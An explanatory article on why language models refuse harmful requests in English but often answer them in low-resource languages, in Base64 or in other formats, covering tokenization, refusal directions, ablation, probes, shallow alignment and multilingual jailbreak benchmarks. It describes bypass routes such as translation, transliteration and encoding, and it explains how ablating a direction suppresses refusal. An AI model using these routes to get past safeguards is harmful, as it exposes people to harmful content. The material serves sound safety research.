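# How a language model's behaviour depends on the language, encoding and format of its input, and what interpretability shows about refusal

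## Background: how a request enters a model and how refusal is measured

A large language model is a neural network that continues text by estimating what is likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models that their developers have trained further so that the continuation reads as a helpful reply. The developers also train the models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with violence or fraud. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal.

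A model may refuse a request in one form and answer the same request in another, such as in Yoruba instead of English, in an encoding instead of plain text, or as a multiple-choice item instead of an open question. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three openly available models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, which the study defines as those with more than 1% of the text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They refused 43.9% in low-resource languages, those with less than 0.1%.

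To explain such a gap, researchers have to look at what happens between the request and the reply. The harmless question "What is the capital of France?" is enough to illustrate most of the terms they use.

### From text to tokens

A model computes with numbers, so a program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* points out that a space before a word can change which token represents it. The question about France typically becomes seven tokens, one for each of its six words and one for the question mark.

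Vocabularies usually hold between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Many developers build them by byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from small pieces and repeatedly merges the pairs that occur together most often in a sample of text. Frequent words become single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces, which can be as small as individual bytes for scripts that the sample barely covers. Each developer has its own vocabulary, so token counts differ even for English words. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) counts nine tokens for "antidisestablishmentarianism" in Claude and five in Gemini or Grok.

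### The chat template

Before a user's message reaches the model, software wraps it in a chat template, a set of marker tokens that show where each message begins and ends and whose message it is. The label for the speaker is called a role tag. The common roles are system (directions on how the model should behave), user, and assistant (the model's own replies). Many models also have a role for results from a tool such as a web search.

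Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, documentation for a widely used software library, stresses that a chat is still a single sequence of tokens for the model to continue. In a typical template, the sequence for the France question is a marker that opens the user's turn, the seven tokens of the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without the last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. Earlier turns also stay in the sequence. In Calvin University's teaching notebook *Language Model Inputs and Outputs*, students ask about the capital of France, add a follow-up question, and print the whole conversation as one document.

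The markers vary between models. Hugging Face describes two chat models that were built from the same base model but use different markers, and warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), a study of role tags, reports that different model families use entirely different token sequences for the same role. A role tag is a few tokens in the same stream as everything else, and it affects the reply only because the model learned in training to respond differently to what follows it.

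### Layers and the residual stream

Each token number selects a vector, called an embedding, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position: the running vector to which every layer of the model adds its output. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer as two additions. If xᵢ is the vector at position i when the layer begins, then

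yᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ′ = yᵢ + FeedForward(yᵢ)

and xᵢ′ goes on to the next layer. (The formulas leave out some details, such as normalisation.)

The attention step has many attention heads, each of which brings information from earlier positions into the current one. The feed-forward block, often called an MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token.

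Barolo illustrates the effect with the word "bank", which enters with the same embedding in a sentence about a river and in a sentence about a deposit. The two vectors then diverge as the layers add context. Attention heads can't use information from later positions, so the first position whose vector can reflect a whole question is the question's last token. Researchers studying how a model represents a request therefore usually read the residual stream there, or at the template markers that follow.

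After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one number z for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts these numbers into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u))

where the sum runs over all tokens u. After the France question, "The" and "Paris" would be likely candidates. The software picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces an end marker. Both Arditi and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so removes chance from the choice.

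### Safety training and what counts as a refusal

Developers first train a model on a large body of text. The resulting base model continues any text, including a harmful request. Developers then fine-tune it on conversations in the chat format. This stage includes safety training, which uses examples of good refusals, or judgements about which of two replies is better, to make refusal more likely after harmful requests while keeping ordinary answers likely after harmless ones.

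This training adjusts the same weights the model uses for everything else, and it changes the model's next-token probabilities. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B with its base version on harmful questions and ranks tokens by how much their probabilities differ. It keeps the top 50 as "safety tokens", following earlier work which found that alignment acts mainly on a small set of tokens. Deployed assistants may also have separate filters that block a request before the model answers, but experiments that run an open model directly do not include them.

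A simple way to count refusals is to search each reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues use this method, but acknowledge that it detects memorised refusals without showing whether the rest of the reply is coherent or harmful. They therefore add a second score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognise harmful content. A list of English phrases is also of little use when the model refuses in Amharic. Aziz and colleagues use another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to classify each reply instead. When people checked 600 of its classifications, they agreed with 92.5%. It more often labelled a reply as a refusal when it wasn't one than missed a real refusal, so the absolute refusal rates in that study, including the 43.9%, may be somewhat too high.

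Studies can also mean different things by "refusal", so their refusal rates can measure different things. In one experiment in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and counted the answer "No" as a refusal token. A commenter on the forum version of the paper objected that answering "No" is not declining to answer. The researchers replied that their "refusal rate" measures how often the model produces refusal tokens, which may be shallower than a true refusal.

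### One question, several routes

The form in which a request reaches the model, as distinct from what it asks, is its input route. Language, encoding, prompt format and role tag are all part of it. Here is the France question by four routes:

| Route | The question as sent | What the tokenizer does with it |
|---|---|---|
| English, plain | What is the capital of France? | Seven tokens, nearly all whole words |
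| Hindi, plain | फ्रांस की राजधानी क्या है? | Words or pieces of words, depending on the tokenizer |
| English, in Base64 | V2hhdCBpcyB0aGUgY2FwaXRhbCBvZiBGcmFuY2U/ | Fragments that mostly match no word |
| English, multiple choice | Which city is the capital of France? A. Lyon B. Paris C. Nice D. Lille | Whole words plus option letters |

Base64 is a standard way of writing data as plain characters, used for example in email attachments. Capable models can often read it. In one of the security researcher Carlini's tests, a model receives a history question in Base64 and must answer in Base64. The multiple-choice route leaves the words readable but makes a single letter a complete answer. A fifth route would keep the English sentence unchanged and deliver it under the tool role tag.

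A model receives text as a sequence of numbered tokens, and the same request produces a different sequence in each language. OpenAI published token counts for one greeting when it introduced a new tokenizer in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024). The greeting takes 24 tokens in English, 28 in French, 31 in Hindi and 45 in Telugu. With the previous tokenizer, it took 90 in Hindi and 159 in Telugu.

Larger measurements rely on parallel text, meaning the same sentences translated into many languages. Somide (2026) explains in *The African Language Tax* that if the meaning is the same, a difference in token counts must come from the language and its script. On GPT-5's tokenizer, Yoruba needs 1.85 times as many tokens as English, and Amharic needs 7.36 times as many. Serval (2026) finds in *The Invisible Language Tax* that even French needs 31% to 58% more tokens than English on seven current tokenizers.

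The choice of tokenizer can affect the number of tokens as much as the language does. In Serval's figures, Hindi takes 1.34 times as many tokens as English with Google's Gemma 3 and 4.56 times as many with Alibaba's Qwen3. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) gives a ratio of 4.43 for the older Qwen2.5, one of the models in which Aziz and colleagues measured refusal. A high ratio suggests that the sample used to build the tokenizer contained little of the language. It doesn't show how often the model will refuse, because the model's layers may still combine the fragments into the same meaning.

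### Recognition failure and action failure

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers the same request in Yoruba. Either the model does not represent the Yoruba request as harmful (a recognition failure), or it does, but that representation does not produce a refusal (an action failure). The central question in this field is which of these failures occurs and how.

The reply alone does not show which of the two failures occurred, because in both cases the transcript contains a harmful request and an answer. Aziz and colleagues call the failures "observationally indistinguishable". Asking the model afterwards whether the request was harmful does not resolve this. The follow-up question is a new input, and a correct "yes" does not show that the model made the same judgement while composing its first answer.

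Zhao and colleagues sort requests into four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and accepted, harmless and accepted, and harmless and refused. The dispute is about the harmful requests that the model accepts. An action failure is more likely if their internal activations resemble those of refused harmful requests, and a recognition failure is more likely if they resemble those of ordinary harmless requests.

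A model that detects a kind of content need not respond to it in one particular way. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) reports on four models that answered politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Simple classifiers applied to the models' activations could tell sensitive questions from ordinary ones in all four, with 93.8% to 99.0% accuracy. Reviewers nevertheless found propaganda in 94% of the outputs from Qwen2.5-7B and accurate answers in 88% of those from GLM-4-9B. Political sensitivity is a different property from harmfulness, so the result does not settle the question about Yoruba.

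The answer also affects how to fix the model. The model probably needs more training to learn the representation if it lacks one, but may only need adjusting if the representation is already there.

### Reading and changing activations

Most studies of this question use a few vector operations. Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how these operations work.

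Researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and each time record h, the residual-stream vector at a chosen layer and position. Let a be the average of h over the harmful requests and b the average over the harmless ones. The difference-of-means direction is

v = (a − b) / ‖a − b‖

where ‖a − b‖ is the length of the difference, so that v has length 1. If a = (4, 7) and b = (1, 3), the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v = (0.6, 0.8).

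The score of a request x is the dot product of its vector with the direction:

s(x) = h · v

A request with h = (5, 5) scores 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. The average harmful request in this example scores 8, and the average harmless one scores 3.

Ablation removes the direction from the vector:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Ablating v = (0.6, 0.8) from h = (5, 5) gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The new score is 0, and the part of h at right angles to v is unchanged. If the model refuses less often after ablation, the direction was contributing to refusal.

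Steering goes the other way and adds a multiple λ of the direction:

h′ = h + λv

With λ = 5, the harmless average moves from (1, 3) to (4, 7), which is the harmful average. If the model now refuses harmless requests, the direction can produce refusal. Arditi and colleagues reported both effects from a single direction in each of 13 chat models.

Neither test establishes what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call their vector a refusal direction. Aziz and colleagues build theirs in essentially the same way, from harmful and harmless requests, but call it a harmfulness direction, although they also show that removing it reduces refusal. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the two, taking a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's request and a refusal direction from the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers. A claim about "the harmfulness direction"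 is therefore hard to assess without knowing which token position the researchers took it from.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from h. The usual choice is logistic regression,

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c)))

where p is the estimated probability that the request is harmful, and training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant c. The score s(x) with a cut-off works as a probe too. To judge one without fixing a cut-off, researchers use the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the share of all harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful request has the higher score. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

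Suppose three harmful requests in English score 7, 8 and 9, and three harmless ones score 2, 3 and 4. The harmful request scores higher in all nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 1, and a cut-off of 6 separates the groups. In a second language, the harmful requests score 3, 4 and 5 and the harmless ones 0, 1 and 3.5. The harmful request still scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, for an AUC of 0.89, but no harmful request reaches 6. If refusal begins near that score in every language, the model will answer all three harmful requests, even though a probe can separate them from the harmless ones nearly as well as in English. Aziz and colleagues report this sort of downward shift in low-resource languages. It fits neither label perfectly, because the information is still present, which rules out a complete failure of recognition, but it is weaker than in English, where the model reliably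 refuses.

Probes also need controls, because a classifier with thousands of dimensions and few examples can fit almost any labelling. Frank found that probes for political content could reach 100% accuracy, but so could probes trained on shuffled labels. When Frank held out a whole category of questions during training and tested on that category, the real probes kept 91% to 100% accuracy, while those trained on shuffled labels fell to chance. Even a sound probe shows only that a researcher can extract the information. Ablation and steering are needed to test whether the model uses it.

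A sparse autoencoder drops the requirement that researchers decide in advance what to look for. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each h as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of a feature, and each f is a number for how active that feature is, usually zero. If the list of directions contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (3, 4) can be written as 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. Training favours the sparser version, which uses one feature instead of two. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts that activate it, so the name is an interpretation that further tests have to support.

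### Matched pairs

These measurements all depend on which requests go into the two sets. Arditi and colleagues took their harmful requests from four collections made for safety testing and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions. Such sets differ in subject as well as harmfulness, so a direction computed from them may partly reflect the difference in subject.

A matched pair reduces that risk. It consists of a harmful and a harmless request on the same subject, worded as similarly as possible, such as a request for help writing a fraudulent email and a request for help recognising one. Frank's pairs even keep the same syntax. Both requests also use the same language and encoding, for example both in Hindi or both in Base64. When researchers subtract one average vector from the other, anything that the subject, language or encoding contributes equally to both cancels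 out.

The refusal rate on harmful requests can be misleading on its own. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in some encoding but also refuses 85% of matched harmless requests in that encoding, it is mostly refusing because of the encoding. Behavioural studies can guard against this by measuring the harm gap, which is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on matched harmless requests sent in the same form.

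Translation is the weak point of the design. A poor translation into Yoruba can make the phrase that made a request harmful unclear. If the model then answers, the experiment will record a failure to refuse, even though the model may have understood the Yoruba sentence correctly.

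## Theory: why refusal might not follow the meaning of a request

A model may refuse a harmful request in English but answer a perfect translation of it. The cause may lie in the range of text that safety training covers, the part of the reply that it changes, or the layers where the model represents meaning. If refusal depends on whether an internal score passes a cut-off, a modest change in that score can also produce a large change in refusals. More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model.

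### Mismatched generalisation

A model learns to read many languages and formats during pretraining, which uses far more text, and more varied text, than safety training does. It may therefore be able to follow a request in a form in which it has never seen an example of a refusal. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls this mismatched generalisation, meaning that the model's ability to follow requests extends to forms where its refusals do not.

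Their clearest case was Base64. Large models probably pick it up from web text and learn to follow instructions written in it, while safety training is unlikely to include such unnatural-looking inputs. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, and inferred what the safety training lacked from how the models behaved.

On this account, the gap should be largest for forms that a model reads well but that safety training left out. A model that can't read a language can't give a useful answer to a harmful request in it. A more capable model reads more forms, so there are more in which it could understand a harmful request but fail to refuse it. Wei and colleagues warned that scaling up might worsen the mismatch unless developers extend safety training too. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

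Later work has tried to define what it means for safety training to cover a form of input. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the idea in terms of the domains of language that each stage of training includes, and says that the specific reasons for failures remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attributes the mismatch to overfitting, in which a model learns the patterns of a small set of safety examples too closely.

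The main difficulty with this account is that refusal often does generalise. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (Dumas, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier findings that safety training on English data alone carries over to other languages. A language's absence from safety training therefore can't fully explain why refusal fails in that language. The account also needs a measure of how far a new form is from the training examples, but doesn't supply one. Nor does it distinguish a failure to recognise harm from a failure to act on that recognition, since either the representation of harm or its link to refusal could fail to generalise.

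### Shallow alignment

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked instead at the reply. They asked at which positions a chat model's predictions differ from those of its base model, and measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the chat model's probability for token t, q(t) is the base model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose only two openings are possible, one that refuses and one that complies. If the chat model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the base model 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76. If the two models give the same probabilities, it is 0.

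Qi and colleagues paired 330 harmful instructions with harmful answers and measured how far the safety-trained model's predictions diverged from the base model's at each token of the answers. For both Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later on. They call this shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training mainly changes the first few output tokens and leaves later predictions close to the base model's.

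They also tested whether a refusing opening is enough to prevent harmful answers. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, and the base version of Gemma-7B to 85.4%. When the researchers began each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a sentence that starts this way tends to continue. Safety training can therefore succeed on standard tests just by making such openings likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat, the safety-trained version, began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

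Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than this. People who write example replies don't naturally write one that starts to help and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model is scored on replies it has generated itself, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, few harmful continuations are left to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues mathematically that once a refusal has begun, the next tokens are already predictable, so the gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights) is small at later positions. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes shallow alignment to gradients that concentrate on early tokens.

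Shallow alignment has a consequence for differences between languages, although it wasn't proposed to explain them. If safety training mostly raised the probability of a few English openings, such as "I cannot", it may have little effect on a reply in Amharic or a single-letter reply to a multiple-choice item. The model could recognise the harm and still answer, which would be an action failure. The language of the reply should then matter as well as the language of the request, and a Yoruba request that asks for an English reply should meet more refusals than one that asks for a Yoruba reply.

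This account is harder to apply to reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, so their first tokens are no longer the start of the answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes earlier work on poorly aligned reasoning models, many of which correctly identified harmful prompts. Their refusal scores stayed high through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply just before the answer. The training method also affects how much the changes from safety training are concentrated on the opening tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current models as shallowly aligned, but it trains a model to assess the request and then produce a decision token. The resulting changes spread across the assessment and peak near the decision.

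Some researchers now call safety alignment "shallow" when it is concentrated in a few model components, as well as when it is concentrated in a few output positions. These are separate claims, because many components could contribute to one opening token. As evidence of concentration in components, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites work that traced safety alignment in Llama models to 50 attention heads. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds the evidence compatible with shallow alignment in selected models and settings, but not enough to establish that alignment training affects only style.

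### A shared middle

Whether a model that refuses a request in English also refuses it in Yoruba may depend on whether it represents the two versions similarly at any layer. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) summarises a common view of multilingual models, in which early layers map the input language into a shared space of concepts, middle layers work on those concepts, and late layers map the result into the output language.

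Much of the evidence comes from the logit lens, a technique that converts an intermediate layer's vector into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied it to Llama-2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. When the model translated the French word "fleur" into Chinese, intermediate layers gave the English word "flower" before the final layer gave the Chinese one. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the lens showed no meaningful candidate in layers 1–40, a higher probability for English than Chinese in layers 41–70, and the reverse in layers 71–80.

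Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, compared the vectors themselves using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. Across 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences, translations had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. They found related effects for program code and for arithmetic, where the vector for "5+3" resembled the one for "five plus three". The shared space may therefore represent some inputs other than natural language, but this may not extend to Base64, which is far less common in training text than code or arithmetic.

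The model also uses this space. Wu and colleagues found that adding the difference between the vectors for "Good" and "Bad" to Llama-3's activations changed the sentiment of Spanish and Chinese text about as effectively as using the equivalent words in those languages.

Researchers disagree over whether the shared space is neutral or centred on English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that it is centred on English. When models generated Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared in intermediate layers for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which was trained on 23 languages. Steering towards a topic also worked better with vectors computed from English than from the output language, whereas in a neutral space the source language should make little difference. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not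 Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found that internal predictions across 11 languages develop broadly as they do in English, and they too suggest an English-centred process.

The case for language-neutral concepts rests partly on activation patching, which copies a vector from one run of a model into another. Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept across several languages and inserted the average into a translation task. Llama 2 7B translated better with the average, which should have been an unusable mixture if concept and language were inseparable. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its middle layers still developed features that respond to several languages, so a model doesn't need English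 to develop shared features.

The most plausible reading is that models share concepts across languages and that these concepts are biased towards the dominant training language. Wendler and colleagues similarly described the internal common language as concepts biased towards English. Wu and colleagues found that the middle layers of Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, favoured Chinese even for English input. In BLOOM, whose training mixture is more balanced, no language clearly dominated, although translations still had similar vectors.

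Part of the disagreement also comes from the tools. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied several methods to the same activations. The logit lens suggested more English than a method that finds the language whose typical activations are closest to a given vector. But English can't be only an artefact of the lens, because Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, also found it with patching. In a 34-layer Gemma model, they found a default English signal at layers 15–16, content at layer 17 and the final target language only at layer 24.

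Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, question whether the middle layers are language-neutral. They trained classifiers to identify about 200 languages from the activations of Llama 3.2 1B. The F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, stayed between 0.88 and 0.91 at every layer. *Double Trouble* (2026) reports a related effect in bilingual models, where the position of English concepts depends on the other training language, most strongly in the middle layers.

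Neither result rules out shared meaning, because one vector can carry both meaning and language. Schut and colleagues write such a vector as a sum, which suggests what could happen to refusal:

h = m + l

Here m is the part that depends on meaning and l the part that depends on language. If v is a harmfulness direction, the score is

s = m · v + l · v

If l has no component along v, a request gets the same score in every language, and refusal learned in English should carry over. If l does have a component along v, the language raises or lowers the score of every request, harmful or not, by the same amount. The model may also fail to assemble the meaning properly, which weakens m. Harrasse and colleagues saw signs of this in Arabic, where the tokenizer often split words into small fragments and the model was reassembling them in layers up to the third.

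Applying these findings to refusal is an inference, because the experiments mostly used translation, factual questions and ordinary text. Researchers have measured the overlap between languages more directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using attribution graphs, which trace connections between features.

### A threshold model

The effect of a shifted score is easiest to see in a model that reduces refusal to one rule: refuse when the harmfulness score exceeds a cut-off. The numbers here are an illustration and don't come from any real model. Suppose scores for harmful requests follow a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, written N(3,1), scores for harmless requests follow N(0,1), and the cut-off is 1.5. With Φ for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value, the refusal rates are

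harmful: Φ(3 − 1.5) = Φ(1.5) ≈ 93%

harmless: Φ(0 − 1.5) = Φ(−1.5) ≈ 7%

For a randomly chosen harmful request and a randomly chosen harmless one, the harmful score minus the harmless score has mean 3 and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The AUC is the chance that the harmful request scores higher, Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.98. It depends only on the distance between the two means, so it doesn't change when both move together. The table shows what happens when a different input route moves the scores but the cut-off stays at 1.5.

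| Change in scores | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Harm gap (before rounding the rates) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 7% | 87 points | 0.98 |
| Both means fall by 1.5 | 50% | 0.1% | 50 points | 0.98 |
| Both means rise by 1.5 | 99.9% | 50% | 50 points | 0.98 |
| Only the harmful mean falls, to 2 | 69% | 7% | 62 points | 0.92 |

When both means fall, the model answers half of the harmful requests, even though a probe can separate harmful from harmless requests just as well as before. The model refuses nearly all harmful requests and half of the harmless ones when both means rise, which could happen if an unusual format looks suspicious in itself.

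The same refusal rates can result from a change in the scores or in the cut-off. If the scores stay the same and the cut-off rises to 3, the model again refuses 50% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones. That would be a clear action failure, because the representation of harm is unchanged. Distinguishing the two cases requires measuring the scores, as Aziz and colleagues did.

The cases also differ in how easily a developer could fix them. If both means have fallen by 1.5, lowering the cut-off to 0 makes the model refuse 93% of harmful requests and 7% of harmless ones, as it did originally. If only the harmful mean has fallen, lowering the cut-off to 0.5 restores the 93% rate for harmful requests, but the model then refuses 31% of harmless ones. To avoid these extra refusals, the model needs a better representation of harm.

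Refusal in real models may depend on more than one score. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that in some model families refusal depends on a small, separable harm feature and hardly at all on the model's wider moral representation. But in GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, arguments about a request could move the decision toward or away from refusal. A fixed cut-off on a fixed score describes those families better than it describes GPT-OSS.

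### A bound on prompt sensitivity

Small changes of wording or format can alter a reply even within one language. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, derive a limit on the size of this effect. Let h₀ and h₁ be the vectors for two prompts with the same meaning, and let f(h) be the log probability of a particular next token. A first-order Taylor expansion approximates f near h₀ by a straight line:

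f(h₁) = f(h₀) + ∇f(h₀) · (h₁ − h₀) + remainder

The gradient ∇f(h₀) says how quickly f changes as each component of the vector changes. If the vectors are close, the remainder is small enough to drop:

f(h₁) − f(h₀) ≈ ∇f(h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the dot product of two vectors is never larger in size than the product of their lengths. Therefore, to first order,

|f(h₁) − f(h₀)| ≤ ‖∇f(h₀)‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

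The log probability can change a lot between two prompts only if the model is sensitive at that point or the prompts' vectors are far apart. Liu and Chu tested 11 models of at most 4 billion parameters with 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between prompts with the same meaning grew from near 0 to about 70 across the layers, and the upper bound on the change in log probability grew with it. Forcing the distance to zero at a chosen layer reduced prompt sensitivity, which is evidence that the distance helps cause it. In most of the models, the template explained more of the variation in output scores than the question did.

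This growing distance may not conflict with a shared middle, because the two studies used different measures. Wu and colleagues compared the directions of vectors, with unrelated sentences as a baseline. Liu and Chu measured absolute distance, which can grow simply because the vectors get longer.

A bound of this kind can't explain why refusal fails, because it only limits how large a change can be. For example, if the gradient of a token's log probability is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and the difference between two prompts has length 5, the bound is 2.5. If the difference is (3, 4), the log probability rises by 2.5, which makes the token about 12 times as likely. If the difference is (4, −3), the log probability doesn't change, because 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.

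The bound is also the same for a rise and a fall, so it can't predict whether a new format will bring more refusals or fewer. It covers only one token, although a refusal can begin in many ways, and it doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Translation and encoding may also move the vector so far that the dropped remainder matters. Liu and Chu name the first-order approximation and the single token as limitations.

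### What each account predicts

Most of the predictions below are inferences, because few of these accounts were originally meant to explain refusal across languages. Some of the sharpest contrasts are in the column on training data.

| Account | Recognition of harm inside the model | Refusal rates | Effect of added training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched generalisation | Could be present or absent | Lowest for harmful requests in forms the model reads well but safety training omits | Refusal examples in the missing form help most |
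| Shallow alignment | Can be present even when the model answers | Lower when the reply doesn't start with a familiar refusal | Examples with refusals in new reply languages, or later in the reply, help more than further standard ones |
| Shared middle | Similar in languages that reach the shared space, weaker in others | Similar across well-represented languages, lower where the model assembles meaning poorly | English safety examples also help in other languages; poorly represented languages need more general text |
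| Threshold: both means fall | Separation intact, but all scores lower | Lower for harmful and harmless requests | A small adjustment to the scores or the cut-off may be enough |
| Threshold: only the harmful mean falls | Weaker separation | Lower for harmful requests only | The model needs a better representation of harm; a lower cut-off alone causes more refusals of harmless requests |
| Prompt-sensitivity bound | No prediction | May change in either direction | No prediction |

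## Behavioural experiments: the same request in another language or encoding

The most direct way to compare a model's behaviour across languages and encodings is to send the same request in each and score only the replies. These experiments are simple enough to run in dozens of languages. Their results depend heavily on what the researchers count as a refusal and on whether they also send harmless requests in the same languages and encodings.

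### Eighteen languages

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three open models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Aya-Expanse-8B. It sorted 18 languages into tiers by the amount of training data available for each.

| Tier | Languages |
|---|---|
| 1 (high-resource) | English, Spanish, Chinese, German, French |
| 2 | Arabic, Russian, Korean, Japanese |
| 3 | Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Swahili |
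| 4 (low-resource) | Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní, Javanese |

The benchmark starts from 385 harmful prompts in AdvBench, an English dataset. GPT-5.4 rewrote each one as a harmless request, and human reviewers confirmed that the two had the same sentence structure and length. Google Translate then produced the versions in other languages. Besides ordinary translation, the benchmark includes three variants. Code-switching mixes another language into an English sentence, transliteration spells a translated request phonetically in a different script, and translationese passes the text back and forth between two languages so that small shifts in wording build up. Across 18 languages, this gives 385 × 2 × 4 × 18 = 55,440 prompts.

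To score the replies, the researchers translated them back into English and gave them to WildGuard, a model that detects refusals. They counted any reply that WildGuard didn't label a refusal as a successful attack. Under ordinary translation, Llama failed to refuse about 8% of harmful prompts in Tier 1 and more than 70% in Tiers 3 and 4, including 97% in Zulu and all of them in Yoruba. On average in Tier 4, Llama failed to refuse nearly 80% of the prompts, Qwen about 55% and Aya about 35%. *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for four West African languages, likewise reports refusal falling from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in those languages.

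The amount of training data doesn't fully explain the failure rates. Swahili is in Tier 3, but Aya failed to refuse 95% of harmful prompts in it, far above Aya's Tier 4 average. The rates also differed between variants. Translationese raised Aya's rate in Korean from 14% to 51%. The rates for code-switching varied less from tier to tier. With transliteration, the rate was 99% for Korean on Llama, but 0% for Yoruba and Scottish Gaelic on both Qwen and Aya.

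Ifebi and colleagues conclude that the effect of transliteration depends on a language's script. That makes the result for Gaelic hard to explain, because Gaelic already uses the Latin alphabet. Converting it to Latin letters should hardly change it, yet Qwen's rate went from 90% to 0%. A fault in the conversion or the scoring seems at least as likely an explanation. The figures for Aya in Tier 4 conflict with each other. The study classes 95% of language-variant combinations as compliant, but reports an average of 35% under ordinary translation and 0% for two of the five transliterated languages.

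The evidence has two larger gaps. The study doesn't report having speakers of the languages check the translations, and it lists translation quality as a limitation. It also collected replies to the harmless half of every pair but doesn't report how often the models refused them. The benchmark therefore shows that the models refuse harmful prompts less often, but not whether they still treat harmful and harmless requests differently.

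### Replies that neither refuse nor help

A model with poor Yoruba may produce text that is neither a refusal nor an answer. The Minionese study discards replies that are very short or in the wrong language, but rambling text in the right language would pass that filter and count as a successful attack.

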